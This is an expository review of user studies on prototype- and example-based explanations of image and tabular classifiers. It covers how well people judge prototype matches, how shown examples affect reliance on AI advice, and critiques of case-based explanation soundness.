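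The second test is more worrying because a similar problem could arise by accident, for example if a hospital collected its images of healthy and sick patients from different machines. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG, a common file format that leaves faint traces. Three ProtoPNets trained this way were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs of the same 100 species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate when no test photographs were compressed. The test photographs of the other 100 species were identical both times. If the networks were equally accurate on both halves at first, their accuracy on the formerly compressed half fell to about 10% to 20%.

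The similarity scores also fell, although the photographs looked almost the same to a person. So the networks had used the compression traces to recognise those species. Someone reading the explanation would have seen one bird's wing matched to another's, which looks like a good reason. Compressing a random half of the images during training restored most of the lost accuracy and made the scores more stable, but didn't fully solve the problem. This fix also requires knowing about the traces in advance.

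Prototypes can reveal a shortcut when it is visible. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, describes a network for classifying skin lesions that learned prototypes of coloured patches. These patches appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor who saw one as a prototype would immediately know that something was wrong, but would get no such warning if the network had relied on a compression trace.

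### Showing people the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond to these explanations. (This is not the Kim who developed the Bayesian Case Model.) They recruited 50 people online for each study and compared ProtoPNet with three other methods. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and branches on whether each prototype is present. GradCAM and BagNet use no prototypes and produce heatmaps of the regions that contributed to a prediction.

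In one task, participants saw a bird, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions and had to pick the correct prediction. The researchers hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. For ProtoPNet, they also hid the similarity scores and asked people to rate each match themselves.

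| Method | Correct predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Picked the right one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% |
| GradCAM | 72% | 67% | 71% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% |

The last column covers only birds the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%. ProtoPNet's matches therefore contained some useful information, but people believed more than half of its wrong predictions. A heatmap without prototypes helped people more in the four-way task.

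Kim and colleagues also compared people's ratings of the matches with the models' similarity scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, or almost none. For ProtoPNet the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people and the models judge similarity differently.

The evidence for this is weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. The reported $p$ values of 0.49 and 0.12 match what correlations over ten items would give, and with ten items a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in magnitude to be significant. The paper's wording also implies that agreement would appear as a negative correlation. If so, −0.52 could be moderate agreement that the test was too small to confirm.

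### Good prototypes, poor matches

A larger study measures the quality of a prototype separately from the quality of its matches. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, trained six part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and other similar animals. As a baseline, they added ACE, which groups similar image segments but doesn't classify images. Online workers had to pass a qualification test, and each batch of questions included some with known answers to catch inattentive workers.

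The study had three parts:

- **Prototypes.** People saw two prototypes from different methods, each outlined on its training photograph. They chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype was a region that someone could point to and say "this is a bird because of this part".
- **Matches.** People saw two pairs of images. Each pair showed a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph. They chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept, or both or neither. The prototypes were the most important ones for the network's decision.
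- **Decisions.** People saw a photograph with its ten highest-scoring prototypes, their matches, their relative scores and a number for each prototype's class. They had to guess which class the network had picked.

The first two parts also had versions without the options "both" and "neither", which gave broadly similar rankings. The versions with those options show what share of each method's output people found acceptable:

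| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | Not tested |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

Acceptance rates for prototypes vary widely between networks, but the rates for matches are low for all of them. People accepted almost all of TesNet's prototypes but rejected more than half of its matches.

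It's hard to know how low 43% is, because the study didn't measure what a good score would be. It could have included pairs that a person had chosen, such as the wings of two birds of the same species, and measured how often people accepted those. People accepted only 31% of ACE's pairs, which came from groups of images that an algorithm had put together because they were similar. ACE may group images badly, or people may have been strict.

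Davoodi and colleagues explain why a network can be accurate even when its prototypes are poor matches. A classifier only needs an image to be closer to a prototype of the right class than to the prototypes of the wrong ones. If the nearest fox prototype is at distance 5 and the nearest wolf prototype is at distance 6, the network classifies the image as a fox, even if the image has little in common with the fox prototype. They saw this most clearly when they gave TesNet just one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal. It was still about 88% accurate, but the prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched.

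### Why people could still predict the decisions

People predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions but accepted only 40% of its matches. Both results are possible because people could predict the decision without looking at the pictures. Suppose the ten rows list class 17 seven times, with relative scores between 100% and 80%, and class 52 three times, with scores around 75%. Anyone would answer 17 from those numbers alone. The instructions encouraged this by telling people to look at the class numbers.

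The result for ProtoPool supports this interpretation. Its prototypes can belong to several classes, so the researchers listed three class numbers next to each one. This made the answer harder to infer from the numbers, and accuracy fell to 49%. Looking at the pictures apparently wasn't enough to compensate. The obvious control would be to show the same scores and class numbers without the photographs. If people still predicted about 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions, the pictures would add nothing to this task.

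The test was also easier than predicting an arbitrary decision, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the ten highest-scoring prototypes alone led to the same decision as the full set. Ten prototypes were enough for most of ProtoPNet's decisions on birds but only 12% of ProtoPool's. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool reached the same decision only 39% of the time.

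So the 96% shows that people can follow the last step, in which the network adds up its scores, but not that they understand why a region got a high score. HIVE reports a similar gap. Its participants understood how a simple decision tree works, answering 86.5% of questions about it correctly, but when they used ProtoTree's prototypes to judge whether its predictions were right, they did no better than chance.

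Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE on several grounds. It tested only two part-prototype networks, on one dataset. It asked people for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people interpret the scale differently. It used species labels to judge prototypes, though nothing indicated that participants knew the differences between 200 species. It marked regions with rectangles, which can include a bird's wing when the network responded to the branch behind it. Davoodi and colleagues instead used outlines that follow the region of high similarity. HIVE also sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores, unlike the real classification process.

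Most of these objections are fair, and the one about rectangles is important because a misleading rectangle could make a good match look bad or a bad match look good. The objection about hidden scores is weaker, because a study has to hide the scores to find out what the pictures convey by themselves. In HIVE, people who saw ProtoPNet's matches without scores identified the right class 55% of the time, while people in the later study, who saw scores and class numbers, predicted its decision 96% of the time. The designs differ in many other ways, but the gap suggests that people in the later study relied mostly on the numbers.

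### Making each prototype show one thing

Part of the difficulty is that a single picture doesn't show which property a prototype responds to, as with the two red, round objects that Poché and colleagues describe. Elhadri and colleagues describe attempts to fix this, such as showing several regions for each prototype or separating colour from shape and texture. Showing several regions can expose another problem, because the regions sometimes have little in common.

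Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, let users repair such prototypes. They started with PIP-Net, a part-prototype network that illustrates each prototype with the ten regions that activate it most. If a user sees a mixture of, say, heads and wings, they label some regions A and others B. The program then copies the prototype and trains the original to respond to A and the copy to B, changing only the two prototypes' weights.

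Fifty-four people tried this, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. An algorithm had picked the ten prototypes in each network that seemed most inconsistent. People agreed that 92% of the bird prototypes, 86% of the car prototypes and 71% of the pet prototypes were inconsistent. After the split, they rated 88%, 84% and 80% of them as more consistent than before. In a separate test with automatic splitting, accuracy on birds stayed at 84.3%, but on computer-generated birds it fell as the number of splits increased.

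People were rating the results of their own labelling, so they may have been inclined to see an improvement. A random split into two smaller groups would have been a useful control. A more objective measure is "purity", the share of a prototype's top regions that show the same part of a bird. Automatic splitting raised it from 0.84 to 0.90. Michalski and colleagues list a purity of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree, but both used an older convolutional network. PIP-Net reached 0.63 with that same network.

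ProtoTree's low purity helps explain its results with people. They accepted 90% of its prototypes because each picture, seen alone, showed a recognisable part of an animal or a car. But the regions that activate the same prototype apparently come from many different parts of the bird, so a match with a new photograph will often look wrong. Higher purity should make matches more sensible, although the user study measured only whether a prototype's own regions belonged together, not whether they resembled a region in a new image.

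### Generated prototypes and heart traces

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) takes its prototype images from an image generator instead of the training data. It is designed for cases where the original data are private, such as medical records. It works on an ordinary, already trained classifier, so its prototypes are post-hoc. It rotates the classifier's internal features so that each one corresponds more closely to a single visual concept, then reverses the rotation in the final layer so the predictions stay exactly the same. It then adjusts the generator's prompts until the generated images strongly activate one feature and few others.

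In a user study by Borycki and colleagues, participants had to pick the set of prototypes that fitted a photograph. On ImageNet photographs, they were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent, two rival methods that take their prototypes from real images. This is encouraging, but the study used only three ImageNet photographs, and the paper describes the wrong options inconsistently and doesn't state how many people took part. Participants were also asked to rate how similar the prototypes looked to the photograph, which is the information needed here, but the paper doesn't report the ratings.

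The most direct evidence of better matches comes from medicine. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ProtoPNet learns its prototypes from labels, so those prototypes only have to separate the classes. *ProtoSSL* first learns 1,000 recurring patterns from recordings without labels. For each diagnosis, it selects the patterns that are most active when the diagnosis is present and least active when it isn't. It then projects each selected pattern onto a real recording, as ProtoPNet does.

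Seven final-year medical students judged explanations for 20 recordings from ProtoSSL and from a network that had learned its prototypes from labels, without knowing which network had produced which. They accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% of the other network's. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing, compared with 67.9% of the other network's. Both differences have a $p$ value of 0.0156, the smallest this test can give with seven people, so all seven must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions.

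The network with the less convincing prototypes was the better predictor. If you take one recording with a diagnosis and one without, the network trained on labels ranks them correctly 90.0% of the time on average, and the version of ProtoSSL in the study does so 88.1% of the time. This fits the explanation that Davoodi and colleagues gave: features that separate classes well needn't be the ones that people recognise. (Further training with labels raised ProtoSSL to 91.1%, but the students didn't judge that version.)

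ProtoSSL's 82.9% is not directly comparable with TesNet's 43% on photographs, because the students who rated ProtoSSL had medical training, saw only correct predictions, and judged whether a match was convincing rather than which of two pairs was closer. The network trained on labels reached 67.9% under the same conditions as ProtoSSL, so ProtoSSL accounts for only 15 points of the 40-point difference.

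The mismatch between people and networks has probably narrowed for some networks, but it remains. Prototypes have become more consistent, and ProtoSSL produced clearly better matches than the competing method on one kind of data. Elhadri and colleagues still describe the gap in similarity judgments as unresolved. A convincing test would repeat the matching task on photographs with both old and new networks, and include cases the networks got wrong.

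Even a perfect score on that task would not rule out the problem from the JPEG test, where the regions looked alike but the network had relied on something invisible. Asking people whether two regions look similar can't detect this. Elhadri and colleagues suggest changing one property of an image at a time, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. In the JPEG test, removing the compression from the bird images was enough to show that the network had relied on it.

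## Do examples help people predict and check an AI?

People often treat an AI's answer as advice and make the final decision themselves. Researchers have tested whether it helps to show examples next to the advice, but "helping" can mean at least five things:

- how often people correctly predict what the AI will answer;
- how often their final decision is right, which is the joint accuracy of the person and the AI;
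- how often they follow wrong advice (over-reliance);
- how often they reject right advice (under-reliance);
- how well they say they understand the AI.

An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose the archive's classifier labels each photograph as an X-ray or not, and the archivist decides whether to accept each label. Suppose also that seeing similar photographs next to a label makes the archivist readier to accept it:

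| Outcome | Label alone | Label with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 30% | 50% |
| Joint accuracy if the classifier is right 80% of the time | 70% | 78% |
| Joint accuracy if the classifier is right 50% of the time | 70% | 67.5% |

With only two possible labels, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer. The examples here reduce under-reliance from 30% to 15% but raise over-reliance from 30% to 50%. Joint accuracy therefore rises if the classifier is right more than 57% of the time and falls if it is right less often. Researchers usually set this rate by choosing how many of the AI's mistakes to include, so a change in joint accuracy is hard to interpret without the two reliance rates.

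### Predicting the AI's answer

Examples did not help people predict a simple system's advice in the first of two experiments in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). Forty-five healthy adults imagined having type 1 diabetes and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them using fixed rules about factors such as sleep, exercise and temperature. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw an if-then rule. A third group saw the advice with a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, and a different one in which the opposite advice had.

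After 18 practice situations, all participants predicted the system's advice for 30 new ones. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved these predictions ($p = 0.26$). Rules helped people identify which of three factors had decided the advice, but examples did not ($p = 0.80$). With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

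How well people felt they understood the system was almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted it (−0.007). People who saw rules had a stronger sense of understanding than people who saw only the advice, but their predictions weren't significantly better.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, got a more positive result with photographs of birds. They split 274 people into four groups. Each group saw the AI's suggested species either alone, with the important pixels highlighted, with two examples, or with both highlighting and examples. The examples were the two training photographs most similar to the photograph being classified, as measured by the network's internal features. In one part of the experiment, people saw four new birds with their explanations and had to work out which species the AI had named.

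When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had named, people whose explanation included examples did 34 percentage points better than people who saw only highlighted pixels. When the AI was right but only one neighbour matched its answer, they did 29 points worse. Both results make sense if people identified the neighbours and gave their species as the answer, much as Davoodi and colleagues' participants could predict ProtoPNet's decisions by reading the class numbers. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that people could have worked out what the AI predicted without knowing why. Each combination of right or wrong answer and good or poor match was also tested with only one photograph, so an unusually easy or hard bird could have affected the results a lot.

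Prototypes may help people notice when an AI is outside its normal conditions. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vamshi and Yang describe a program that drives a car in a racing game. Each action has a prototype, which is a real scene from earlier driving, and the program chooses an action by comparing the current scene with these prototypes. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups judged how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes.

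The groups gave similar ratings to ten ordinary scenes, in which the car drove safely. The other ten contained new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. People who had seen prototypes rated these scenes more accurately, while the others tended to overestimate safety. Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings but report no averages or significance tests.

A person could do well on this test by calling every unfamiliar scene unsafe, because the car failed in all of them and in none of the familiar ones. The prototypes show ordinary roads, so they would make the unfamiliar scenes stand out. It is useful to know that a self-driving car fails in unfamiliar scenes, but a few random pictures of ordinary driving might work as well as the prototypes. A harder test would include unfamiliar scenes that the car handles safely.

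Counterfactual examples, which show what would have to change to get a different answer, seem to help a little. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) summarises an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned how a formula estimates blood alcohol. On new cases, people who trained with counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the control group.

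### Deciding with the AI's advice

In van der Waa and colleagues' second experiment, another 45 people made the insulin decisions themselves. The system's advice was now right only two-thirds of the time, because some of its thresholds were slightly wrong. For example, any temperature above 26 degrees called for a higher dose, but the system applied this rule only above 31. People learned in practice rounds that the system made mistakes, and then made 30 decisions with its advice and explanations.

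People who saw examples followed the advice much more often than people who saw the advice alone ($p < 0.001$). Differences between the three groups accounted for 36% of the variation in how often people followed it. But the number of correct decisions didn't rise significantly ($p = 0.19$).

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuaded people even when the advice was wrong. They report only how often people followed advice overall, but arithmetic supports their conclusion. With two options, following one more piece of advice either corrects a wrong decision or makes a correct one wrong. If examples led someone to follow six more pieces of advice but make only two more correct decisions, four of the six were right and two were wrong. Over-reliance must therefore have risen unless the number of correct decisions rose as much as the number of times people followed advice.

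Casolin and colleagues measured the two kinds of reliance separately. In the main part of their experiment, people named the species of 12 birds, saw the AI's suggestion for each one, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. Recording a first answer is useful because someone who agrees with wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it. The researchers calculated two rates for each person:

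$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

| What people saw | First answers right | Final answers right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
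|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Advice and highlighted pixels | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Advice and examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Advice, highlighted pixels and examples | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Compared with advice alone, examples made people about 8 percentage points more likely to accept a correction (roughly 0.2 standard deviations) and 9.5 points less likely to keep a right answer (roughly 0.35). These effects offset each other, so accuracy rose by about the same amount with examples (7.3 points) as without them (7.2 points).

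The evidence that examples weakened people's resistance to wrong advice is reasonably good but imprecise. Casolin and colleagues found a significant drop when they compared the two example groups combined with the group that saw only advice, but the 95% interval ran from 1 to 25 points. Each person's rate of relative self-reliance is also rough, because it depends on at most the five birds for which the AI gave wrong suggestions, and the researchers assigned 50% to anyone whose rate they couldn't calculate.

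Highlighting the important parts of the examples didn't help either. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) had noted that this combination had little user testing, and that one of the tests was a pilot with ten people and no control group. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, people who saw examples with highlighting had the lowest final accuracy and the least resistance to wrong advice, though they didn't differ significantly from people who saw examples alone.

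Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a clear advantage for examples. (This is not the Chen who led the work on ProtoPNet.) Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases with an AI that was right on ten of them. For eight cases, they saw how much each feature or word had contributed to the AI's answer. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the true answer and the AI's answer for each.

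| Task | No AI | AI with feature scores | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they had alone, and better than the AI's 62.5%. The improvement over no AI was significant for professions ($p = 0.04$) but not quite for income ($p = 0.07$). Chen and colleagues describe these numbers as exploratory, since they mainly wanted to hear people think aloud as they decided. One participant was leaning towards "psychologist" but switched to "teacher" when an example mentioned the same book club as the biography.

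The strongest results for examples come from *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Thirty-three employees of a US national laboratory decided whether to accept a classifier's identifications of leaves. They judged 27 leaves in each format, and the classifier was right on 20 of them. The examples were leaves from the training data of the species the classifier had named, and the nearest leaves of other species. Participants also did the task with the classifier's identification alone, and after every decision they learned whether the classifier had been right.

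Yang and colleagues found that examples increased good decisions, defined as following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. They report representative effects of a 0.84 standard deviation rise in good decisions and a 1.01 standard deviation fall in over-reliance, though the interval for the fall runs from 0.42 to 1.66.

Other experiments also disagree. Casolin and colleagues report that Humer and colleagues found examples useful for spotting wrong advice about images, while highlighted features had no significant effect. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested explanations on predictions about reoffending and forest cover. According to Casolin and colleagues, feature-based explanations in that study helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but examples did not.

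Examples can also affect how people reason about a model's mistakes. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, watched 14 physicians use a model that classifies heartbeats. When shown which parts of the trace were important to the prediction, the physicians often looked for reasons why a wrong prediction might be right. They could better judge whether the case was ambiguous or the model had learned something wrong when they saw similar heartbeats from the training data. They could also edit the heartbeat and watch the prediction change, which may account for some of the improvement.

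But similar cases can also make mistakes look reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes an experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane in which people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits, a fifth of which were wrong. People found individual errors more acceptable when they saw similar cases, but the cases didn't make up for the system's poor overall performance. Asking people how much they trust a system could therefore miss an effect on single decisions. In Ford and Keane's study of Kannada digits, typical examples helped people spot errors better than nearest neighbours did, but trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two groups of people.

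### Why do the experiments disagree?

The four experiments with the most detailed results on decisions differ in more than their tasks:

| Experiment | People | Advice right | Compared with | What the examples showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | 45 | 67% | Advice alone | A past success of the same advice, and a contrasting case | People followed more advice, with no significant gain in accuracy |
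| Yang and colleagues | 33 | 74% | Advice alone | Leaves of the named species and of others | Better decisions and less over-reliance |
| Chen and colleagues | 26 | 62.5% | No AI | Two similar cases, with the true answers and the AI's answers | Accuracy 10 to 11 points higher |
| Casolin and colleagues | 274 | 58% | Advice alone | Two similar birds, without names | Same gain in accuracy, less resistance to wrong advice |

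The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compared people who had an AI's advice and examples with people who had no AI, so their gain of 10 to 11 points includes the benefit of the advice. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, advice alone raised accuracy by 7 points. If it had done the same for Chen and colleagues' participants, the examples would have added only 3 or 4 points. This is a rough guess, because the tasks are very different. Chen and colleagues also found that examples beat feature scores by 7 to 10 points with the same AI, but without an advice-alone condition, we can't tell whether the scores did harm. The baseline can't explain why Yang and colleagues found a benefit, since they compared examples with advice alone.

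Yang and colleagues' result may have more to do with what people knew about leaves. Participants saw one leaf of each species during training. Someone who later read "hazel" next to a leaf, and didn't remember what hazel looks like, could hardly check the answer without the pictures of hazel that the examples supplied. Casolin and colleagues gave everyone a reference picture of each bird species, including the people who saw advice alone, so their examples had less to add. A page from a field guide might have helped Yang and colleagues' participants as much as the examples did, although it would explain nothing about the classifier. Showing random leaves of the named species would test this.

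The most convincing explanation is whether the examples support the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues showed the AI's past answers, so people could see when it had been wrong about a similar case. Across both tasks, people made 78 decisions with examples in which the AI's advice was wrong. Their published counts can be added up by how the AI had done on the two examples:

| AI's answers on the two examples | Decisions | Right without AI | Right with AI and examples |
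|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| At least one right | 55 | 23 | 14 |

When the AI had got both example cases wrong, people usually rejected its advice. Otherwise, they did worse than they had alone. So both the benefit of examples and the over-reliance that others found appeared in the same experiment, depending on what the examples revealed. Two wrong answers were also a reliable warning, because the AI's advice was never right when it had got both examples wrong. A line of text stating that the AI had got the two most similar cases wrong might have worked as well, without showing the cases.

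Casolin and colleagues left out the true labels and the AI's labels to keep the amount of information similar across formats. In ten of their 12 trials, including four of the five where the AI was wrong, both neighbours belonged to the species the AI had named. Someone who was unsure about a bird would usually have seen two similar birds that seemed to confirm the advice. Van der Waa and colleagues' examples were even more one-sided, because one of the two always showed the same advice succeeding. It isn't surprising that people followed the advice more often. But Yang and colleagues' examples included other species, so a leaf with the wrong label could look more like one of those. The advantage of typical examples over nearest neighbours in Ford and Keane's study fits the same pattern.

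How easily people can compare examples also matters. Yang and colleagues showed people leaves either as photographs or as circular charts of their measured features. People made better decisions with photographs, by 1.9 standard deviations, a much larger difference than the study found between ways of arranging the examples on the screen. Ford and Keane's participants took 13 seconds per digit with typical examples and 16 with nearest neighbours, so typical examples may be easier to compare.

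Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues on why people over-rely on AI advice. The studies support the view that people check an explanation when checking is easy or a right answer is worth more to them, and otherwise accept the advice. This might help explain the good results of Chen and colleagues, who paid people $35 and asked them to think aloud. About a third of Casolin and colleagues' participants were online workers who earned $1.20 plus five cents for each right final answer. But making examples easy to compare isn't enough if they support a wrong answer, and could even make them more persuasive.

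A person's own skill affects whether they benefit from relying more on the AI. Casolin and colleagues split people by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's. The less accurate people improved in every group. Among the others, only those who saw advice alone improved, and the evidence for that was weak. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because someone who is right 40% of the time will usually gain by following advice that is right 58% of the time, while someone who is right 80% of the time has to choose carefully when to follow it.

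Technical knowledge seems to matter less, though the evidence is limited. Yang and colleagues recruited people with and without a background in machine learning or data analysis and couldn't establish a difference in how well they used the advice. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of people's backgrounds either, but most of their participants had used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

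An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone the same advice and reference pictures. It would vary only whether the examples come from the named class alone or from several classes, and whether people see the AI's past answers on those examples. It would also need a group that sees only the advice.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

User tests are rare compared with the number of explanation methods. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a review of 62 papers by Anjomshoae and colleagues. Nearly all the papers stressed that explanations serve users, but 41% hadn't tested their explanations on any. In *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), Keane and Kenny surveyed systems that explain a neural network with similar cases. They read 90 of their 1,102 search results in full, and 34 of those described such a system. The share of papers that tested users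 should therefore be calculated out of those 34 rather than all 1,102.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley suggest that AI models could help by acting as participants. They ran versions of five human experiments on 14 language models that can process images as well as text. For decisions with advice, they rebuilt Chen and colleagues' tasks. Each model judged 416 cases per task in three conditions: without an AI's advice, with advice and feature scores, and with advice and two similar cases.

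Kenny and colleagues then checked whether ranking the three conditions by the models' accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by people's accuracy. For income, people did best with examples, then with no AI, then with feature scores. For four models, the order was the same. For nine, two neighbouring conditions were swapped, giving a rank correlation of 0.5, and for one the correlation was 0.87.

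This is weaker support than it seems, because with only three conditions even a random order has a positive correlation half the time. The human order also depends on the difference between 61.1% with no AI and 60.6% with feature scores, which was far from significant ($p = 0.88$). A model gets a correlation of 0.5 whether it swaps those two, which is no real mistake, or puts no AI ahead of examples, which misses the main finding. On the biographies, the models were so accurate without advice that the examples had little room to help.

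If a model does better when shown similar cases, the cases contain useful information. People may still not use it, especially if comparing the cases takes effort. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method only as a complement to human studies. They also note that their comparison with a no-AI condition can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the advice, a limitation the original experiment shares. Separating the two would have taken only another 416 answers per task from each model.

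## Does a similar case show why a model decided as it did?

An example can help someone make a better decision and still leave them with a false idea of how the model reached its answer. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against using similar training cases to explain a model, unless the model itself works by comparing cases. Dodge gives four reasons: people rate these explanations poorly, the distance between two cases often means little, the explanation is unsound for most models, and it needs training data that may be private or unavailable. (An explanation is sound to the degree that everything in it is true of the model.)

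### Do people find similar cases unfair?

The evidence on ratings comes mainly from two studies of perceived fairness. One, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), used fictional stories in which a computer turns someone down. In one story, Sarah fails to qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year. Other versions give the weight of each factor, the changes that would get Sarah a different answer, or statistics for people in her demographic groups.

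Sixty-five people saw all four kinds of explanation for a decision about the same person. They rated the decision process as less fair, and its factors as less appropriate, with a similar case than with the list of changes. But most of these differences disappeared in a study of 325 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation or none. That study is probably closer to real life, since someone who is refused a loan usually gets one explanation.

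In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers, about 40 for each kind of explanation, to rate the fairness of a real model's predictions. The model was a logistic regression trained on records of 4,222 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. Ratings were slightly lower with case-based explanations than with two of the other kinds, but neither difference was quite significant ($p = 0.06$ and $0.08$), even after the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes to race and machine learning. Dodge later called case-based explanation "the worst of the bunch", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

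A low fairness rating can also be the right reaction. The study included defendants for whom a change of race alone would have changed the prediction. They are close to the model's decision boundary, so the outcomes of similar past defendants tend to split about evenly. Participants rated these predictions less fair than the others, and the gap seemed larger when the explanation showed similar cases than when it listed factors ($p = 0.07$). An explanation that made these predictions look fair would be worse. Still, an even split shows only that the prediction is weak, whereas an explanation that describes what would have to change to get a different prediction can reveal that race made the difference.

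### What does a distance mean?

Dodge points out that the same distance between two cases can matter a lot in one part of the data and not at all in another. Two defendants may differ by one prior conviction and get opposite predictions, while two others differ by the same amount and get the same prediction. Someone who sees only a similar case can't tell which situation applies.

Missing features are a further problem, because they can change which case is nearest. Suppose three past customers differ from Sarah on two features:

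| Customer | Difference on feature 1 | Difference on feature 2 | Distance using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Beth | 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Cara | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |

Ann is nearest if the insurer has recorded both features, Beth if it has recorded only feature 2, and Cara if it has recorded only feature 1. Insurers and courts never have every relevant fact about a person, so the case they find nearest may not be the one they would find with better records.

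The missing features are a good reason not to treat Claire's accident as strong evidence about Sarah. They are a weaker objection to using Claire to explain the model, because the model doesn't have them either. To explain the model, the distance between cases has to reflect how the model uses the features it has.

### When the cases contradict the prediction

Dodge's most serious objection concerns soundness. Showing similar cases is a sound explanation of a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the classifier uses them to decide. But a logistic regression adds up weighted features and never retrieves a past case, so similar cases don't show how it reached its decision. In an interview that the paper quotes, Dodge said "you are lying to people" if an explanation assumes the wrong kind of model.

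One of Dodge's examples concerns a defendant called Iliana. The explanation states that the training set contained ten people identical to her, six of whom reoffended. To see how such an explanation can refute itself, suppose that only four of the ten reoffended and that the model has just two features:

| Group | People in the training data | Reoffended | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, no prior convictions | 100 | 30 | 32% |
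| Younger, no prior convictions | 100 | 45 | 43% |
| Older, prior convictions | 100 | 45 | 43% |
| Younger, prior convictions | 10 | 4 | 56% |

The last column shows what a logistic regression fitted to these numbers would estimate. The regression starts with odds of reoffending of 0.46 for an older person with no convictions, and multiplies them by 1.66 if the person is younger and by 1.66 if they have convictions. Iliana is younger and has convictions, so her odds are 1.27, which is a 56% chance. The model therefore predicts that she will reoffend, but the explanation given is that 40% of identical people did.

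The ten people identical to Iliana counted against the prediction. If we removed them and fitted the model again, it would give her a 61% chance. Her prediction comes from the other 300 people, each of whom differs from her on at least one feature.

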